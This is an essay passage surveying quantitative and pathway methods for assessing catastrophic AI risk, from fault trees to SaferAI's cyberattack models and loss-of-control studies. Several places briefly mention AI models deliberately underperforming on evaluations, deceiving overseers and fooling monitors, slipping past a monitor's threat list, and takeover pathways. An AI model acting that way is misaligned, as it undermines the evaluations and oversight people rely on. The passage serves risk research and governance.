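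American state laws are less specific. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law prescribes a way to model the risk. California's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is also far lower than GCRI's.

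Most companies rely on if-then rules, adding certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons or AI research, and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. An ability is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who wants to use it, what defenses they face and how much damage they could do. A company that measures only abilities therefore can't tell how much its safeguards help.

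Meta's framework is closer to a fault tree. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says it starts with catastrophic outcomes and then maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce them". The framework's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable one of these scenarios, which could exclude a danger that a competitor's model already poses.

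The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The institute urged Anthropic, whose framework it considered comparatively detailed, to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

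### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues offer companies a way to produce such numbers. They adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes fault trees, and put it into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators.

An assessor begins with a list of the AI's characteristics in three categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet. A fourth category covers the parts of society it could affect. The assessor considers how each characteristic could cause harm, alone or with others, and whether the harm would come from the AI doing something well or badly. The assessor then traces pathways both forward from the AI to society and backward from a harm to whatever made it possible, whereas ASI-PATH worked only backward.

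The assessor then estimates the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, many of them a factor of ten wide. The suggested formula for likelihood is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse).

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being able to break into a hospital's records, there is a 10% chance that someone will use it that way, and such an attempt has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of serious harm, which falls in a band from 0.1% to 1%. Halving any one of the three estimates would keep the result in that band, so the assessor doesn't need to know them exactly.

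The numbers come from tests, earlier incidents and expert judgment, and the assessor has to record the evidence and assumptions behind each. The formula handles dependence between steps by making each step's probability conditional on the step before. Dependence between scenarios is harder to handle, and the framework mostly leaves the assessor to look for combinations and chain reactions. Tests can correct some of the estimates, for example by showing that an AI can break into a system. But failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the AI lacks it, and no test shows how a harm would spread through society.

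### From test scores to ransomware damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wanted more precise results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for estimating how much an AI adds to an existing danger. (This is Steve Barrett, not GCRI's Tony Barrett.)

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
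2. Break each one into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose tests that indicate how useful an AI would be at each step.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if an AI could pass tests of increasing difficulty.
6. Run thousands of simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty.

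Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten ransomware attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by only 20%, the expected damage doubles to about $41 million.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they invited 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and the experts considered five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required about 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

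This took so much work that the team used language models to simulate the experts for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

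In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it seemed to lower the damage. Murray and colleagues think these apparent decreases are partly an artifact of the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. A long upper tail raises a range's average, so cutting it off lowers the expected damage even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues warn against using any of the exact figures to make decisions.

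The method handles some kinds of dependence well, because experts estimate each step of an attack for a given level of AI ability and on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. But the model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, though easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Suppose AI is equally likely to have no effect or to double both the chance of success and the number of attackers. Each factor then rises by 50% on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 2.25-fold increase in successful attacks. The correct average is 2.5-fold, because the two factors always double together.

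Jackson and colleagues say most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. Inputs can be related. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But modeling every link soon takes more data than anyone has, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45.

If an AI deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every model that uses its scores will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other input if they included it.

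As one check on the process, the team secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that one expert was paying attention, but not that the other nine probabilities were correct. A better test, which the team hopes to do, would be to predict the results of experiments in which novices attempt attacks with and without AI. One of the team's models predicts a large rise in certain ransomware attacks once AI can complete all the tasks in one of the benchmarks, and security companies should be able to see that rise in their data.

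A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that it would be better to describe an AI to the experts and ask them directly about the outcome. Murray and colleagues partly agree. Splitting a step can leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging it whole, so they stop when they think further splitting would add more error than it removes. But a direct answer doesn't show which safeguard to strengthen. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models may give very different estimates of total damage but still rank the safeguards in the same order, and that this agreement is useful. GCRI's nuclear model was useful for a similar reason.

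### Pathways without probabilities

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses no numbers, so it avoids the problem of finding them. Chin first describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI or several cause it, and whether it follows a simple chain of events or involves feedback. He then draws a flowchart from a hazard to its consequences and marks where people could intervene.

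| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | An AI that can help make such weapons | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | An AI with hacking skills | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
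| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | They displace human labor | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental harm | Data centers that use a lot of energy | They draw on more carbon-intensive power | Environmental damage |
| Geopolitical conflict | Tension from an AI race | Almost any trigger | War |

In the biological example, someone develops and releases a design tool, and an attacker uses it to design, produce and spread a pathogen. People could limit the tool's abilities at the start of this pathway or prepare for a pandemic at the end. The gradual case offers little to restrict at the start, because the hazard is an AI that does useful work. Chin therefore looks for solutions later in the pathway, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure people without jobs can meet their needs.

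The flowcharts show that one event leads to another, but not how likely each step is or whether several conditions have to hold together. For risks with feedback, Chin recommends other methods. He compares each risk to a historical event, such as the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from the value of American shares in minutes. These comparisons make the pathways easier to imagine but don't test them. Chin acknowledges that the pathway for a sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction.

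### Early signs and ways to survive

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, builds what it calls conditional trees to find which near-term events matter most to a long-term forecast. Experts suggest events that could happen within a few years and would change their minds about a distant outcome, such as human extinction from AI. Forecasters then estimate the chance of each event, and the chance of the outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't.

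Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise that figure to 30%. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to 5% if the event doesn't happen. Learning whether the event happened would therefore move the forecast by eight percentage points on average. A more dramatic event might raise the risk to 90% but have only a 1% chance of happening. Learning whether it happened would move the forecast by only 1.6 points on average, so the first event is much more worth watching.

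All these numbers are judgments, but the method directly addresses dependence between events because it consists of asking how one event affects the chance of another. The forecasts can also be partly checked. If an event was supposed to happen by 2030, people will be able to see whether it did, though not whether the forecasters were right about what it implied for extinction.

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 philosophy paper, starts from four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research that would make it that powerful. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so the failures combine through an AND gate, like the one at the top of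 ASI-PATH.

If each story has a 50% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The condition about earlier failures matters because an AI that is good at deception could make its goals look safe and also fool the people monitoring it, so oversight is least reliable in the cases where people need it. Cutting the chance that oversight works from 50% to 10%, while leaving the other three at 50%, raises the chance of destruction from 6% to 11%. The four probabilities are judgments, and nobody can check the result against experience.

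### Why loss of control is harder to model

SaferAI's method depends on knowing how often people already commit a crime without AI, and a takeover by AI has no such baseline. In the LessWrong discussion, SaferAI conceded that modeling loss of control is very different from modeling a nuclear accident, though it was less sure that this was true of cyberattacks.

Some recent researchers have decided not to calculate a combined estimate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the evidence for each property an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which it calls "weakly plausible". It gives no total because the properties may all be necessary but still not sufficient together, and no tested model shows how they combine. Baum was similarly cautious about multiplying capabilities together in a 2024 assessment of language models.

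Others are looking for substitutes for the missing data. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 AI models for risky behavior and compares the scores with how often the models fail in contained simulations. Each type of risk has five scenarios, each with 20 versions that differ only in surface details. This tests whether the scores predict failures, a check most other approaches lack. But failing in a simulation is very different from taking over the world, and 13 models are a small sample, especially if several come from the same company.

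*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and can adapt. An analyst who claims that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and recover would fail. ASI-PATH has no nodes for these attempts, since it ends when an ASI causes a catastrophe of unspecified size.

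### What GCRI contributed

Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) is the best evidence that later researchers noticed GCRI's work. They reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories that AI companies could adopt. They credit Barrett and Baum with applying influence diagrams, fault trees and event trees to a takeover by superintelligence, and found no other academic work that had reviewed several such techniques for catastrophic AI risk.

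But they didn't recommend following GCRI's example closely. They thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could involve interacting technical, economic and political causes as well as failed components. Neither type of tree is among the ten techniques they selected. They most strongly recommended lists of risk types, structured expert judgment and matrices that rank risks by likelihood and severity.

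Citations in other papers suggest even less direct influence. Chin mentions ASI-PATH in one sentence, as a paper that calls for more research, and takes the idea of pathway modeling from Wisakanto and colleagues. Jackson and colleagues cite nothing by GCRI in their review of the field. Murray and colleagues don't cite GCRI's work in their account of the method either, though they thank Baum among their advisers and reviewers.

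These newer models resemble ASI-PATH mainly because they draw on the same earlier methods of risk analysis. Jackson and colleagues say they were inspired by the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. Anyone who knew these methods could have applied them to AI without having read Barrett and Baum.

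Barrett probably had more practical influence through his later work on standards. He and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote guidance for developers of general-purpose AI that builds on the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The guidance advises developers to consider catastrophic effects early, set limits on the risk they will accept and have testers try to make their systems misbehave. Koessler and Schuett recommend part of this guidance as a starting point for a checklist that companies could complete before developing or releasing a model.

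Krystal Jackson, who worked on that guidance, later helped design a Bayesian network for judging when AI-assisted cyberattacks become an unacceptable risk. The network includes defenses as well as attacks, so a regulator could see how a new safeguard would change the result. It also shows how many probabilities are needed to model dependence fully. An event with ten possible causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, can require 1,024. Jackson and colleagues trace Bayesian networks to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, which they treat as a separate tradition from nuclear risk assessment. Barrett is at least a personal link between this network and GCRI.

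### Failures that nobody listed

Analysts can estimate the probability of a failure only if they have thought of it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central weakness of current AI risk analysis. ASI-PATH has catch-all nodes for unforeseen failures. SaferAI's models could include a similar term for unknown routes to success, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk.

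One response is to search more thoroughly for possible catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues want one group to invent detailed scenarios while a separate group estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. Keeping the groups apart should stop people from discarding a strange scenario because they can't quantify it.

Another approach, system-theoretic process analysis, looks for ways that control could fail, whatever the cause. This engineering method examines the people and devices meant to keep a system safe. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), researchers used a language model to help generate about 250 scenarios, then grouped them into about 30. In one group, a monitor has an accurate view of what the AI is doing but doesn't flag it as dangerous because the behavior isn't on its list of threats. Analysts can find this weakness without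 predicting the behavior, but they can't be sure they have found every weakness.

Nuclear engineers have long worked with incomplete fault trees. The Reactor Safety Study was useful even though its numbers were disputed and critics rightly complained that it understated its uncertainty. It drew attention to small leaks and operator errors when regulators were more concerned with the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

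In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. American aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Designers also have to ensure that no single failure can prevent a safe landing, however unlikely that failure is. Such a requirement protects against some causes that nobody listed, just as a reactor's containment building can limit a leak whatever started it.

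This is a good answer to the complaint that fault trees are incomplete, but it can't yet be fully applied to AI. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands how current models work internally well enough to offer strong guarantees, and they call for research into systems that people can prove safe. Unlike radioactive steam behind a containment wall, a capable AI might also search for a way around its safeguards.

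For now, a high risk estimate from an incomplete fault tree is more useful than a low one. If the listed routes to catastrophe really add up to a 5% risk, that is a good reason to act, because any routes the analyst missed can only raise the total, unless the analyst also overlooked some safeguards. A regulator shouldn't accept a total of 0.01% as proof that an AI is safe, because almost all of the danger could come from routes that nobody listed.
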